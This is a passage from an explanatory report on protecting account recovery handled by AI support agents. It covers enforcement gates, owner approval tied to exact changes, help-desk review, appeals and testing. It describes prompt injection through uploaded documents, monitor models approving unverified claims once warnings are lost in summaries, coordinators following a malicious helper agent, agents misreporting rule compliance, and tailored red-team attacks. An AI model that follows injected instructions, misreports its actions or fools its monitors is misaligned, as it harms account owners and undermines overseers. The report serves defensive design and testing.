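With this design, agents left some tasks unfinished after a refusal. In 42 of the protected runs, an agent could still finish properly, for example by renewing an outdated fact. Depending on the model, agents did so in 9 to 30 of those runs. A refusal protects the account, but the agent still has to understand the refusal and find the permitted way to finish the task.

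An approval rule that is too broad also blocks legitimate work. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each approval applied to one version of a whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. Under that rule, Ines could lose an approved recovery because someone had updated her newsletter preference. The service should tie an approval only to the facts that matter to the decision.

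### Verification status lost between agents

A service may divide a recovery among several models, with one talking to Ines, another summarizing the case and a third deciding whether to approve the next step. If the models pass the verification status along in prose, one of them may omit it.

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave monitoring models 40 risky requests accompanied by a claim that the action was authorized. One version of the open model Llama approved 5 percent of the requests when a note marked the claim as unverified, and 60 percent when the note left out that warning and the claim's source. For a version of Qwen, the approval rate rose from 9 to 98 percent.

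Ordinary processing could remove the warning that information was unverified, even when no attacker inserted any text. Hu found that summarizing models lost the warning in 10 to 13 percent of their outputs, and models that shortened notes for storage lost it in 36 to 90 percent. After a complete chain of summary and storage, three monitors approved between 57 and 81 percent of the risky requests.

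A more careful summarizer helped only a little. It kept some wording about verification 98 percent of the time, but the monitors still approved 43 to 48 percent of the risky requests. The summaries often described the action as authorized before mentioning the missing verification. Hu also told the monitors to reject unverified claims. This worked for some models, but one became more vulnerable and another refused many legitimate requests.

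Most of these models were small, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current ones. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data but didn't test a complete system that does so. The gate goes further by ignoring the agents' notes and reading the verification state directly, so a summary that wrongly describes Ines as verified may confuse the next agent but can't authorize a change.

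Adding another agent as a checker has similar limits. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested coordinating models that consulted four helper agents, one of which had a harmful goal. The coordinators acted on the risky advice in 72 percent of cases on average, even when another helper contradicted it. Changing the labels that showed each helper's model family nearly tripled how often the coordinators obtained the risky advice. The gate should therefore give no weight to a label such as "identity checker" and accept proofs only from services that can authenticate themselves.

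Some designs force an agent to verify before it acts. In *HASTE* (2026), code around the model blocks every change until the agent has looked something up since the user's latest message. The code also compares critical details, such as the recipient of a payment, with information returned by the agent's tools. That comparison might have blocked the Instagram attackers' email addresses, unless a tool had already repeated them in a message such as "code sent".

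The lookup is much weaker evidence in account recovery, because any read-only call counts as a lookup. Opening Ines's record doesn't help the agent tell whether the person typing is Ines. Mao and colleagues likewise found that requiring verification before action helped only when the surrounding software returned enough evidence to the coordinator.

### Designs that contain prompt injection

The gate limits what a misled model can do, while other designs make it harder for hostile text to mislead the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to apply the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

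| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't read their results | Which listed action it chooses |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without powerful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
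| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles the result without seeing it | The value that the first model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside data | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's words once the model has turned them into a request | The request itself |

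Account recovery is unusual because the user may be the attacker. Fixing a plan before opening Ines's uploaded letter stops the letter from adding new actions, but it doesn't help if the request came from a thief. The action selector is more suitable. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a customer service agent sends users to a settings page to change their password and never changes it itself. Microsoft's support agents have a similar limit and direct locked-out users to a separate sign-in helper.

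CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. The model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to other models that have no tools. An instruction hidden in a letter can't add a password reset to the program, but it can alter the information the program takes from the letter. If a thief asks for the reset in the chat, the program will include it, so the service still needs a gate to check the requester's authority.

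Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. This limit applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

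A support agent that resets passwords has all three properties, so it needs such validation under Meta's own rule. Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025, less than five months before it widely released its support assistant. One of the rule's examples limits an email agent to sending messages to trusted recipients, which is closely parallel to the address check that, by Meta's account, failed on Instagram.

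Meta also describes agents that lose one ability before they gain another. For example, a support agent could read Ines's uploaded letter in one session and pass only a document number, in a fixed format, to another session that can propose changes. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and warns that it doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

#### The cost in completed tasks

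Tests of a defence should measure how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that covers CaMeL and nine other defences, measures both. Task completion matters because an agent that refuses every request stops every attack but completes no tasks.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the drawbacks of their patterns but don't measure them. For example, an action selector wrongly blocks a legitimate request that its designers didn't anticipate, while fixing a plan in advance has only minor drawbacks when the right actions don't depend on outside text. Meta gives no measurements either. Santos-Grueiro's results are more useful for estimating a gate's drawbacks because they separate legitimate changes from cases where a refusal forced the agent to find another route. The protected system refused none of the legitimate changes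 in the 18-task test.

Those results don't predict how many account owners would recover their accounts. The tests used simulated services and supplied the approvals, whereas Ines has to find her password, open her email and enter a code. Much of the difficulty of recovery comes from the evidence the service requires, which would be the same without an AI agent.

### Whether the model still has enough to do

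One objection is that a strict gate reduces an intelligent agent to an expensive menu. This is fair for some services. If every locked-out user follows the same three steps, the service doesn't need a language model, because a web page can guide them more cheaply.

Recovery is often less orderly. Ines may not know the difference between a passkey and a password, or she may say "the code doesn't work" when she is entering an old one. The agent can work out which recovery methods she can use, explain them in her language and help her set up the new phone. It can also suggest suspending a stolen phone before she thinks to ask.

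This work is hard enough that a good model does it noticeably better than a poor one. In the electricity company test, Meyer and colleagues' agents almost always followed the restriction on customer records but made the correct account changes on only about half of the calls. The model's skill affects how many owners regain access and how quickly, while the gate determines what evidence they need.

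Letting the model waive a required proof would mostly give attackers a new way in, since impostors can tell the same stories as account owners.

### Bugs in the gate

The other objection is that gates are code and can have bugs. The Instagram takeovers support this objection, because Meta blames them on a faulty check in ordinary code. A bug can also be more dangerous than an unreliable model, because every attacker who finds a missing comparison can exploit it every time, while a model that accepts one false story in 1,000 fails only occasionally.

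Code is easier to repair than a model, however. Developers can reproduce a bug, correct it and add a test that fails if the bug returns. When a model wrongly accepts a story, they can train it to refuse that story, but they can't be sure how it will respond to a variation of it.

The code that makes the decision can also be small. Santos-Grueiro used the same 227-line program with several systems and had a computer check mathematical proofs of the rules behind it. The proofs assume that every change passes through the protected component and that the policy includes every relevant fact. They don't cover the Python services that implement the rules, where an error like Meta's could occur.

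Even small gates can have serious bugs. When the approvals in Santos-Grueiro's test services contained only an approval number, the protected systems used one change's approval for another. A 30-line fix made each approval identify the whole change, and the systems then rejected all six mismatched cases. Santos-Grueiro reports that a rival paper's reimplementation of the design accepted 44.5 percent of invalid changes, but objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and that its tests added requirements. The disagreement shows how much the result depends on what the policy covers.

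Checking in two places reduces the danger from a single bug. If the gate and the account system each missed a particular attack in one release out of 100, and their errors were independent, both would miss it in one release out of 10,000. If they shared the same faulty function, both would miss it in one out of 100. Developers should write and test the account system's check separately from the gate's, although a mistake in the written policy could still affect both.

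### What the gate cannot stop

The gate can't stop a thief who has all the required evidence. Suppose someone steals Ines's unlocked tablet, on which she reads her email and has saved her password. The thief can provide both proofs from it, and the gate will bind the thief's passkey. Requiring the printed code she keeps at home would stop this thief, but not a relative who knows where it is.

A gate enforces a weak rule as reliably as a strong one. Meyer and colleagues describe an electricity company that accepts an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as a postal code or the amount of the last bill. A single stolen bill might contain all three, which would let a thief into the account even though the code worked perfectly.

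The verification services can also issue false proofs. If a face check accepts 7 percent of presentation attacks, the gate will accept those results too, as it would a false login record like ServiceNow's. An attacker who takes control of a verification service can create any proof, which is why Santos-Grueiro excludes dishonest issuers from the design's guarantee.

Ines herself might approve the wrong change. An attacker could call her, claim to be from the pension service and persuade her to enter a code that binds the attacker's passkey. The message with the code explains what the code does, but she may not read it while the caller is hurrying her.

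An agent can cause harm without changing an account. Meyer and colleagues point out that their verification tool couldn't stop an agent from inventing facts. A support agent could wrongly tell Ines that her recovery is complete or give her a false phone number for the fraud department.

The gate also blocks honest people who have lost their evidence. If Ines has no password, printed code or usable identity document, she is blocked just as a thief would be, and nothing she tells the agent can change that.

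## Human review, approval and appeal

An account owner who has lost every proof the gate accepts can regain access only if a person steps in. People can also catch the system's mistakes before or after a change takes effect. The owner may approve a change, a worker may review a doubtful case, and someone else may hear an appeal. The table shows one way to divide this work without weakening the gate.

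| Person | Needs to see | May decide | Has no power to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account owner | The exact change, with the old and new values | Whether that one change goes ahead | Approve a change before the service has established who they are |
| Reviewing worker | The original evidence, the checks passed and failed, and recent changes to the account | Whether the evidence is genuine and belongs to the claimant | Change the account directly or waive a required check |
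| Person hearing an appeal | The record of the decision, the reviewer's reasons and the state of the account before the dispute | Whether to freeze the account, undo a change or order a new check | Accept weaker proof than the recovery rules require |

### Approval by the account owner

Suppose Ines is logged in and asks an AI support agent to pay her pension into a new bank account. The agent asks whether to go ahead, and she types "yes". But a hidden instruction in a letter she uploaded earlier makes the agent submit a thief's account number. Her "yes" didn't include an account number, so the system can't detect that she approved a different account.

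*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect against a misled agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that the system carries out. European payment rules already require a customer's approval code to be linked to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and the code becomes invalid if either changes.

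Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU that extends this idea to other actions by AI agents. Ines's change of bank account would go through five steps:

1. The agent submits the change to a gateway that it can't alter.
2. The gateway writes out the complete change in a standard form, stores it and computes its hash.
3. The gateway shows Ines the change on her phone, using the stored details and not the agent's description.
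4. Ines unlocks her passkey, which signs a message containing the hash.
5. The gateway carries out the stored change, once.

The gateway accepts a change Δ only if

hash(Δ) = the hash that Ines's passkey signed

and the approval is unexpired and unused. Altering one digit of the account number produces a different hash, so her approval can't authorize a payment to the thief. However, a passkey signs the message without displaying it. If the agent controlled the screen, it could show Ines her own account number while she signed for the thief's.

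#### What the tests found

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with weaker forms of approval, using software to simulate the person who approves.

| Attack | Success against a weaker design | Success against ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Change the details after approval | 100% when the approval covers a whole session | 0% |
| Use one approval twice | 100% when the approval covers a whole session | 0% |
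| Describe a harmful action as the one the user wanted | 54% when the agent writes the description | 3% |
| Keep sending requests until the user approves one | 100% with no limit on requests | 45–60% with limits |

Tying the approval to the change stopped the first two attacks completely. The third attack also depends on what the approver reads. ASU's screen can include the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. When the simulated approver believed that explanation, attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time even with ASU. Removing the box cut the success rate to 5 percent, which is a good reason to leave the agent's explanation off the screen where people approve account changes.

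Kodathala and colleagues also asked 15 current language models to act as approvers. In one test, an agent tried to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in an outsider. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description of it, and all 15 refused it when they read the gateway's screen, which listed both recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30 percent when they read the agent's descriptions and 98 percent when they read the gateway's screen.

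With the gateway's screen, the models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2 percent. The tests involved no people, so the results don't show how often Ines would notice a wrong account number.

An approval screen can also show too little detail. A simulated approver let through 20 percent of attacks when the screen listed only the payee and amount, as older transaction-signing systems do, compared with 6 percent for the full screen. Account changes need their own list of details, since a new recovery address has no amount or payee.

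Using a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted screen on the agent's own machine. But no experiment attacked that machine's display, so the phone may still help if malware controls the display.

Common tools for building agents often lack safeguards for human approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these tools. In eight, they could test whether approvals were tied to exact actions, and in four of those eight, someone could still change what the system would execute after a person had approved it. They could test seven tools for limits on repeated requests, and none had any.

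#### Approval during account recovery

When a user is locked out, the service doesn't know whether the person approving the recovery is that user. In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues tested, the attacker registers their own passkey for a user who has none, then uses it to approve their own requests. Account recovery would have the same flaw if a claimant could use a new passkey on their phone to approve binding that passkey to the account.

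Kodathala and colleagues also describe a case from another study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner. Two sites in Amft and colleagues' study made a similar mistake by sending the approval request to the same inbox the help request had come from.

An approval in recovery therefore has to come through an authenticator or address that was on the account before the case began. The code emailed to Ines's stored address in the earlier gate example meets this condition.

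### Review by a help-desk worker

A claimant can deceive both language models and help-desk workers. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations.

On 11 August 2023, according to Clorox, a caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a login service. The worker who answered told the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller replied, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," according to a transcript quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The worker then reset the passwords for both the network and Okta.

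The caller then reported trouble with multi-factor login, and the worker reset that too. In later calls that day, the help desk repeated some of the resets and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The attacker took over an IT security employee's account, which had privileged access, in the same way. Clorox took its systems offline, went back to processing orders by hand and now claims $380 million in damages.

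Under Clorox's procedure, workers had to send callers to a self-service verification tool or, if it was unavailable, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox alleges that the worker did neither, and also failed to send the emails that would have alerted the employee and the manager. The fallback might not have stopped the attack, since an attacker could find out a username and a manager's name.

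Cognizant blames Clorox's own security and says it reasonably performed the narrow service it was hired for. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. The contract capped damages but made exceptions for gross negligence and data-related obligations. Because of these exceptions, the court declined to strike out the damages claim at this stage, according to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton. The court hasn't yet decided whether Clorox's account is true.

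If this is true, the help-desk software let a worker reset passwords without the required verification. More training might have made the worker more careful, but an enforced check would have blocked the resets even if the worker had been fully convinced. Workers therefore need the same enforced checks as the AI. Their software should send the same typed requests to the same account system and have no button for skipping a missing proof.

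The worker can still judge evidence that software handles badly, such as a worn licence or a face in poor light. The gate can accept that judgement as one proof, recorded with the worker's name and limited to one account and one change. For valuable accounts, the service can require a second worker to agree, but both may make the same mistake if they see the same misleading summary.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated decision doesn't by itself improve the outcome, and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account of a case is in much the same position as the 15 models that approved the secretly copied email. The reviewer's screen should show the original images and take the list of completed checks directly from the verification state.

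### Training people to spot fakes

SP 800-63A-4, the identity proofing volume by Temoshok and colleagues, requires services to train reviewers for each kind of evidence and test them every year.

| Task | What reviewers learn | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing faces | How to recognize matching and differing features, including in relatives, twins and people who look alike | High-quality images and suitable screens for remote comparisons |
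| Inspecting documents | Genuine layouts, security features and signs of tampering | Suitable tools, such as magnifiers and ultraviolet lights, and retesting when significant new threats appear |
| Detecting forged video | Long delays, poor synchronization, and uneven skin tone or resolution | Unpredictable requests during live calls |

The sections on these tasks set numerical error limits for software but none for people. A service could therefore send a case from a face matcher with a measured false match rate to a worker whose error rate is unknown.

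The effect of review depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 4,750 attackers with forged video and 19,900 genuine users. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers clear 90 percent of the genuine users.

| Forgeries that reviewers recognize | Owners cleared | Attackers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17,910 | 238 |
| 80% | 17,910 | 950 |
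| 50% | 17,910 | 2,375 |

Human review helps thousands of account owners in every row, but it also clears attackers whom the software had caught. A service can reduce this harm by requiring another check after a reviewer clears someone, such as a code sent to an address already on file, before giving them access to the account.

Reviewers also see unusually hard cases. For example, they must confirm a match before a service refuses to enrol someone whose face appears under another name. Temoshok and colleagues require the same training in comparing faces for this work. At the permitted rate of one false match per 1,000 searches, a service that enrols a million people could have 1,000 false matches to review. The software flags these people because they resemble someone already enrolled, so a reviewer will find each pair harder to tell apart than two random strangers.

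### Trusted referees

Some owners can't complete the normal process however many times they try. Temoshok and colleagues recommend offering them a trusted referee, who can make a decision based on individual circumstances. Their examples of people who may need one include older people, people with disabilities, homeless people, and victims of identity theft or natural disasters.

A service that offers referees must tell the public how to reach them, set written rules for their use, and train and certify them. It must also record why a case went to a referee, what evidence the applicant presented and what the referee decided, with reasons for any refusal. This record makes it harder for a sympathetic worker to grant an exception that nobody can later explain.

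Suppose Ines has changed her surname and her new licence doesn't match the pension service's records. A referee can examine her marriage certificate and decide that it explains the difference. The service must still confirm that the person the referee identified owns the account.

Referees also learn to look for distress, confusion and coercion as signs of social engineering. Ines may well be distressed and confused after losing her phone, so these signs are a reason to ask her more questions, not to refuse her outright.

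Temoshok and colleagues also allow an applicant reference, someone who vouches for the applicant's identity or circumstances, at proofing levels 1 and 2. The reference must pass identity proofing at the same level as the applicant or higher, and the service must record their relationship. Ines, whose documents were destroyed in a fire, could have her daughter vouch for her. Proofing the daughter confirms who she is but doesn't show that she is honest, so a dishonest relative may be able to help an impostor pass.

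### Appeals

An account owner may need to appeal after a service wrongly refuses her or gives the account to someone else. Temoshok and colleagues require services to handle complaints about failed checks, delays and compromised accounts. The process must be easy to find and use, and the service must assess how well the process resolves problems. Their section on redress sets no deadline, which matters to someone waiting for a pension payment.

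#### The cost of having no appeal

An account owner may have no way to reach a person, as some victims of the Instagram takeovers found. While the owner waits, an intruder can read their private messages, impersonate them or sell the username.

Another automated process may not correct a mistake if it relies on the records that caused it. Once a thief has replaced an account holder's email address, a system that uses the current address will send its messages to the thief. A human reviewer can check the previous address, but only if the service has kept it and lets the reviewer act on it.

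*Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, an archived text from the Biden White House, describes a patient who went without pain relief because doctors were afraid to override an automated system, even after she had tracked down an explanation for its error. The text calls for timely human consideration and a remedy, which staff can provide only if they have the authority to change the result and are not afraid to use it.

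#### Keeping appeals from becoming the easiest way in

An appeal that can restore access is another recovery route, so the account becomes less secure if the appeal is easier to pass than the other routes. People who appeal are also not a random sample of those refused. If all 4,750 attackers flagged for forged video appealed but only half of the 19,900 flagged owners did, attackers would make up about 32 percent of appeals, compared with 19 percent of the original refusals.

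A service can give the person hearing an appeal considerable power without letting them waive proof of identity. They can freeze the account to stop further damage, though the service must limit repeated freezes because an attacker could use them to harass the owner. They can also undo a recent change, which is often safer than making a new one. For example, if the service restores the owner's old email address and sends a code there, a stranger who wins the appeal still can't read the code.

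Reversing a change can also give a thief control of the account. Ines may have replaced her old address because a thief had broken into it, and the thief could appeal and call her change fraudulent. The service should notify both addresses and hold the account in the disputed state until the claimants provide further evidence. It should also assign the appeal to someone other than the original reviewer, who may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

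If Ines has no remaining evidence, the service can offer her an in-person meeting with a trusted referee. Some owners will fail this check too and lose their accounts permanently. That may be tolerable for an old discussion account but not for a pension. A pension service therefore has to provide a more demanding and expensive route, such as checking her identity against government records in person.

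### EU rights against automated decisions

In the European Union, some refusals may give the account owner a legal right to human intervention. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An automated refusal to restore Ines's pension account could qualify, especially if it kept her from receiving money. Refusing to restore a rarely used discussion account probably wouldn't, but a shop owner locked out of the Instagram account they sell through would have a stronger case.

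The regulation permits such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the service uses face data to identify someone.

A risk score may also count as a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to do business with someone. A company that sells risk scores for account recovery could face the same argument if its customers almost always refuse people with high scores.

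Putting a worker at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, helps organisations judge when a person's involvement is meaningful and notes that court precedents are scarce. A reviewer who examines the evidence and can overturn the result would be a much stronger example of meaningful involvement than a worker who approves every green light and refuses every red one, which would be a weak one.

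It is less clear whether Article 22 helps Ines if an automated system wrongly gives her account to a thief, because the service was deciding on the thief's request, even though Ines suffers the consequences. If the system wrongly refused her own request, the right to human intervention would let her put her case to a person, but that person wouldn't have to accept weaker proof of her identity.

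## Testing and monitoring the whole system

An attacker can take over Ines's account through an old, forgotten web page even if her pension service has sound recovery rules, a gate that enforces them and trained reviewers. Tests of the gate, the model and the live service cover only the routes testers know about, so a team should begin by listing every route into an account.

### Listing every route

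The account database is the best place to start. For each field that holds an email address, phone number or authenticator, the team looks up every program and employee with permission to change it. This search will find the settings page, the phone app and less visible routes such as the help desk's software, bulk imports and the internal functions that the support agent calls. Design documents are less reliable because they describe the planned routes. According to Meta, the Instagram bug was in a code path separate from the assistant, so a diagram of the assistant alone could have left it out.

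The team can then compare the list with a month of recorded changes. If Ines's phone number changed through a route that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete. Testers can also try to recover their own accounts from outside, as Büttner and colleagues did. Büttner and colleagues' maturity model, which rates how a service handles suspicious recovery attempts, can help testers compare the routes they find.

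#### A strong login undone by a weak recovery route

Account access graphs, introduced by Hammann and colleagues in *User account access graphs* (2019), show how one account can give access to another, which a list doesn't. Each node is an account or a means of access, such as a password, a phone or a letterbox, and the links show which nodes give access to others.

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses these graphs to score the security of real users' accounts. If a login needs several things, an attacker must obtain all of them, so the hardest one sets the score. If there are alternatives, the attacker can choose the easiest:

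all of these required: score = max(scores)

any of these accepted: score = min(scores)

Suppose we rate how hard it is for an attacker to compromise each thing that protects Ines's accounts, from 0 (anyone can do it) to 5 (very hard). Her passkey scores 5, her SIM card and the login app on her phone score 4 each, and her passwords score 2 each. Her phone company's help line scores 1, because it will move her number to a new SIM card for anyone who knows her address and date of birth.

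| What the attacker wants | Ways to get it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her phone number | The SIM card, or a call to the help line | min(4, 1) | 1 |
| Her email account | Password and app code, or a texted recovery code alone | min(max(2, 4), 1) | 1 |
| Her pension password | Knowing it, or a reset link sent by email | min(2, 1) | 1 |
| Her pension account | The passkey, or the password and an emailed code | min(5, max(1, 1)) | 1 |

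The account scores 1 even though its passkey scores 5. One phone call can lead to both the password and the emailed code, so they are not two separate proofs.

A stronger passkey wouldn't change the result. If the service stopped resetting passwords by email, the account would score 2. If it required Ines's printed code, which scores 4, instead of the password, the account would score 4. Ines could also raise the account's score to 4 by turning off text-message recovery at her email provider, but the pension service can't see that setting. *How Do Users Chain Email Accounts Together?* (Kraus, Švidroňová and Stobert, 2021) studies how people use one email account to recover another, which hijackers can exploit. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues) notes that each user's links are different, so general security advice is a poor remedy.

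The graph should also include the support agent. If the agent can send a reset link to any address a claimant supplies, the pension password scores 0, and only the emailed code protects the account. If it can also send that code to any address, the account scores 0, however strong the passkey is.

The same graph shows how owners get locked out. When Ines loses her phone, she also loses the passkey, the app and the SIM card. To get back in, she has the phone company move her number to a new SIM card, then recovers her email and finally her pension account. An attacker would take the same route, but closing it without adding another would lock her out. Radomirović (2025) notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that people have lost crucial accounts because such routes were missing.

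The team should redraw the graph as accounts change. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends the method to cover users and attackers who add or remove credentials. For example, an intruder in Ines's email account could add their own recovery number, which might still work after she changes her password.

### Testing the gate without the model

A script can send the gate the same typed requests that the support agent would send, but with faulty proofs. The gate must refuse every one, because it is ordinary code and should behave the same way every time.

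| What the script sends | Required result |
|---|---|
| No proof | Refusal |
| An expired proof | Refusal |
| A proof that the service has already used | Refusal |
| A proof for another account, another action or another new value | Refusal in all three cases |
| A proof from a program that has no right to issue one | Refusal |
| A code sent to an address that the owner has since removed | Refusal |
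| Complete, current proof | The change happens once |

The last row matters because a broken gate that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

The table contains eight kinds of fault. With ten account-changing actions and four entry points, that makes 320 tests, few enough to run whenever the code changes. The script should also send the requests directly to the account system, as a forgotten page might. After each refusal, it should check the account record and outgoing mail, because a badly written function can send a reset link and then report an error.

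To test for an Instagram-style failure, the script requests a reset link for a test account and supplies a well-formed address that has never been associated with that account. If the system doesn't compare the address with those on file, the link arrives on the first attempt.

A chat test could easily miss this bug. Suppose the model turns away 99 percent of claimants who give an unknown address. Fifty test conversations would have only about a 40 percent chance of reaching the faulty code (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Even if one did, the team might blame the model and rewrite its instructions, leaving the bug in place for the next attacker or web page that used the same code.

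Direct tests can share the blind spots of the people who write them. If nobody thought of a rule about unknown addresses, nobody will test for one. A team can reduce this risk by generating thousands of random sequences of requests and checking one property after each:

every recovery message went to an address that was on the account before the case opened

This can catch combinations nobody planned for, such as adding an address in one request and using it in the next. Developers can also check the tests by deleting the address comparison from a copy of the code and confirming that at least one test fails.

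Testers also have to check that each verification service issues a proof only when it has the right evidence, because a gate that passes every test will still act on a false proof, as the ServiceNow flaw showed.

### Testing the model with hostile conversations

Even if the gate works correctly, a deceived model can reveal personal details, give an owner false instructions or keep requesting unwanted codes. Test conversations should differ in more than wording. Some should contain false claims or pressure, some should include a document with hidden instructions, and some should develop a story over many messages or switch languages. The tests should also include honest but confused owners, because otherwise an agent that helps nobody would look safe.

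Testers should grade what the agent disclosed and which tool calls it made, because agents sometimes misreport whether they followed a rule. They should also record the calls that the gate refused, to show how often the model would have caused harm without it.

#### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets through 300 hostile conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of that clean result is

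(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. For *n* clean runs, it is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1 percent. An agent that failed 1 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing the whole test.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million similar conversations at that rate |
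|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that. One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

Independent results are hard to get. If testers write 30 stories and run each ten times, and the agent always responds to a given story in the same way, they have 30 independent results instead of 300, and the bound is about 10 percent. Testers therefore learn more from new stories than from repeats, but they need some repeats to find out whether the agent is consistent.

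#### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test, and attackers look for different ones. Suppose one approach in 1,000 always fools the agent. Testers who try 300 approaches at random have about a 26 percent chance of finding it. Once an attacker finds and shares it, as happened on Telegram with the Instagram method, the agent fails every time someone copies it.

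In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute tested agents that read hostile text while doing office, banking and travel tasks. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11 percent of the time. The institute then worked with British testers to design attacks for the particular model, and the best of these succeeded 81 percent of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. That model is now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the difference between fixed and tailored attacks is still a good reason to pay skilled testers to study the actual agent.

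If the agent can complete a password reset on its own, 10,000 failures could mean 10,000 stolen accounts. With a working gate, the same failures would lead to refused requests, though the agent may still have disclosed information. A team should therefore not try to prove through test conversations alone that an agent is safe enough to reset passwords, because even 300,000 conversations without a failure would not rule out a rate of ten takeovers per million attempts.

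### Monitoring the live service

#### Test accounts that should never change hands

The service can create test accounts with invented owners and raise an alarm if a recovery request for one of them succeeds. If the service only waits for attackers to find these accounts, it will detect attacks slowly. With 1,000 test accounts among 10 million real ones, an attacker who took over 450 random accounts a day, the average during the Instagram abuse, would need about three weeks to hit one. Attackers who want famous names or short usernames might never hit one.

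The accounts are more useful if a script attacks them. Every hour, the script can send requests with faulty proofs, including one with an unknown address, to the live service through every listed route. The abuse on Instagram went unnoticed for weeks. An hourly probe would probably have exposed the missing comparison on the first day if it had used the faulty route.

#### Suspicious changes and disputes

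A reset sent to an address that was not on the account when the case opened should never happen, so one instance is enough to trigger an alarm. A reset soon after a legitimate change of address can be innocent, so the team has to watch how often these resets occur.

Suppose a service normally sees 40 such resets a day. If they occur independently, the count typically varies by about √40, or 6. An attack that adds 30 a day is easy to spot within a day, but one that adds five is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Over 30 days, the smaller attack adds 150 resets to an expected 1,200, where the typical variation is only about 35. The team should therefore watch both daily and monthly totals. Real counts vary more than this, for instance when a new phone goes on sale, so the team should set alarm thresholds from the service's own history.

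Complaints from account owners reveal attacks that looked normal to the software. Temoshok and colleagues recommend tracking recovery attempts, reported fraud, help-desk calls by type and the time taken to resolve disputes. They calculate their main fraud rates across all identity proofing and authentication events, which can hide a problem in recovery. If a service has 10 million logins and 20,000 recoveries a month, and thieves carry out 200 of the recoveries, fraud affects 1 percent of recoveries but only about 0.002 percent of all events. The team needs a separate fraud rate for each recovery route.

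Owners who seldom use an account report a recovery they didn't request late or never. The service can write to a random sample of people whose accounts went through recovery, using contact details that predate the request, and ask whether they made it.

#### Logs that can settle a dispute

For every proposed change, the log should record the model and instructions in use, the tool call, the gate's decision, the proofs, and the account record before and after. It should leave out passwords and the codes themselves. The agent must not have permission to edit the log.

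The team can then match every change in the account database to one approval by the gate. An unmatched change points to a bug or to a route missing from the list. Logs also help after an attack. A record of whether each reset link went to an address already on the account would have helped Meta distinguish victims from owners who had used the tool properly.

#### Removing the agent's write access

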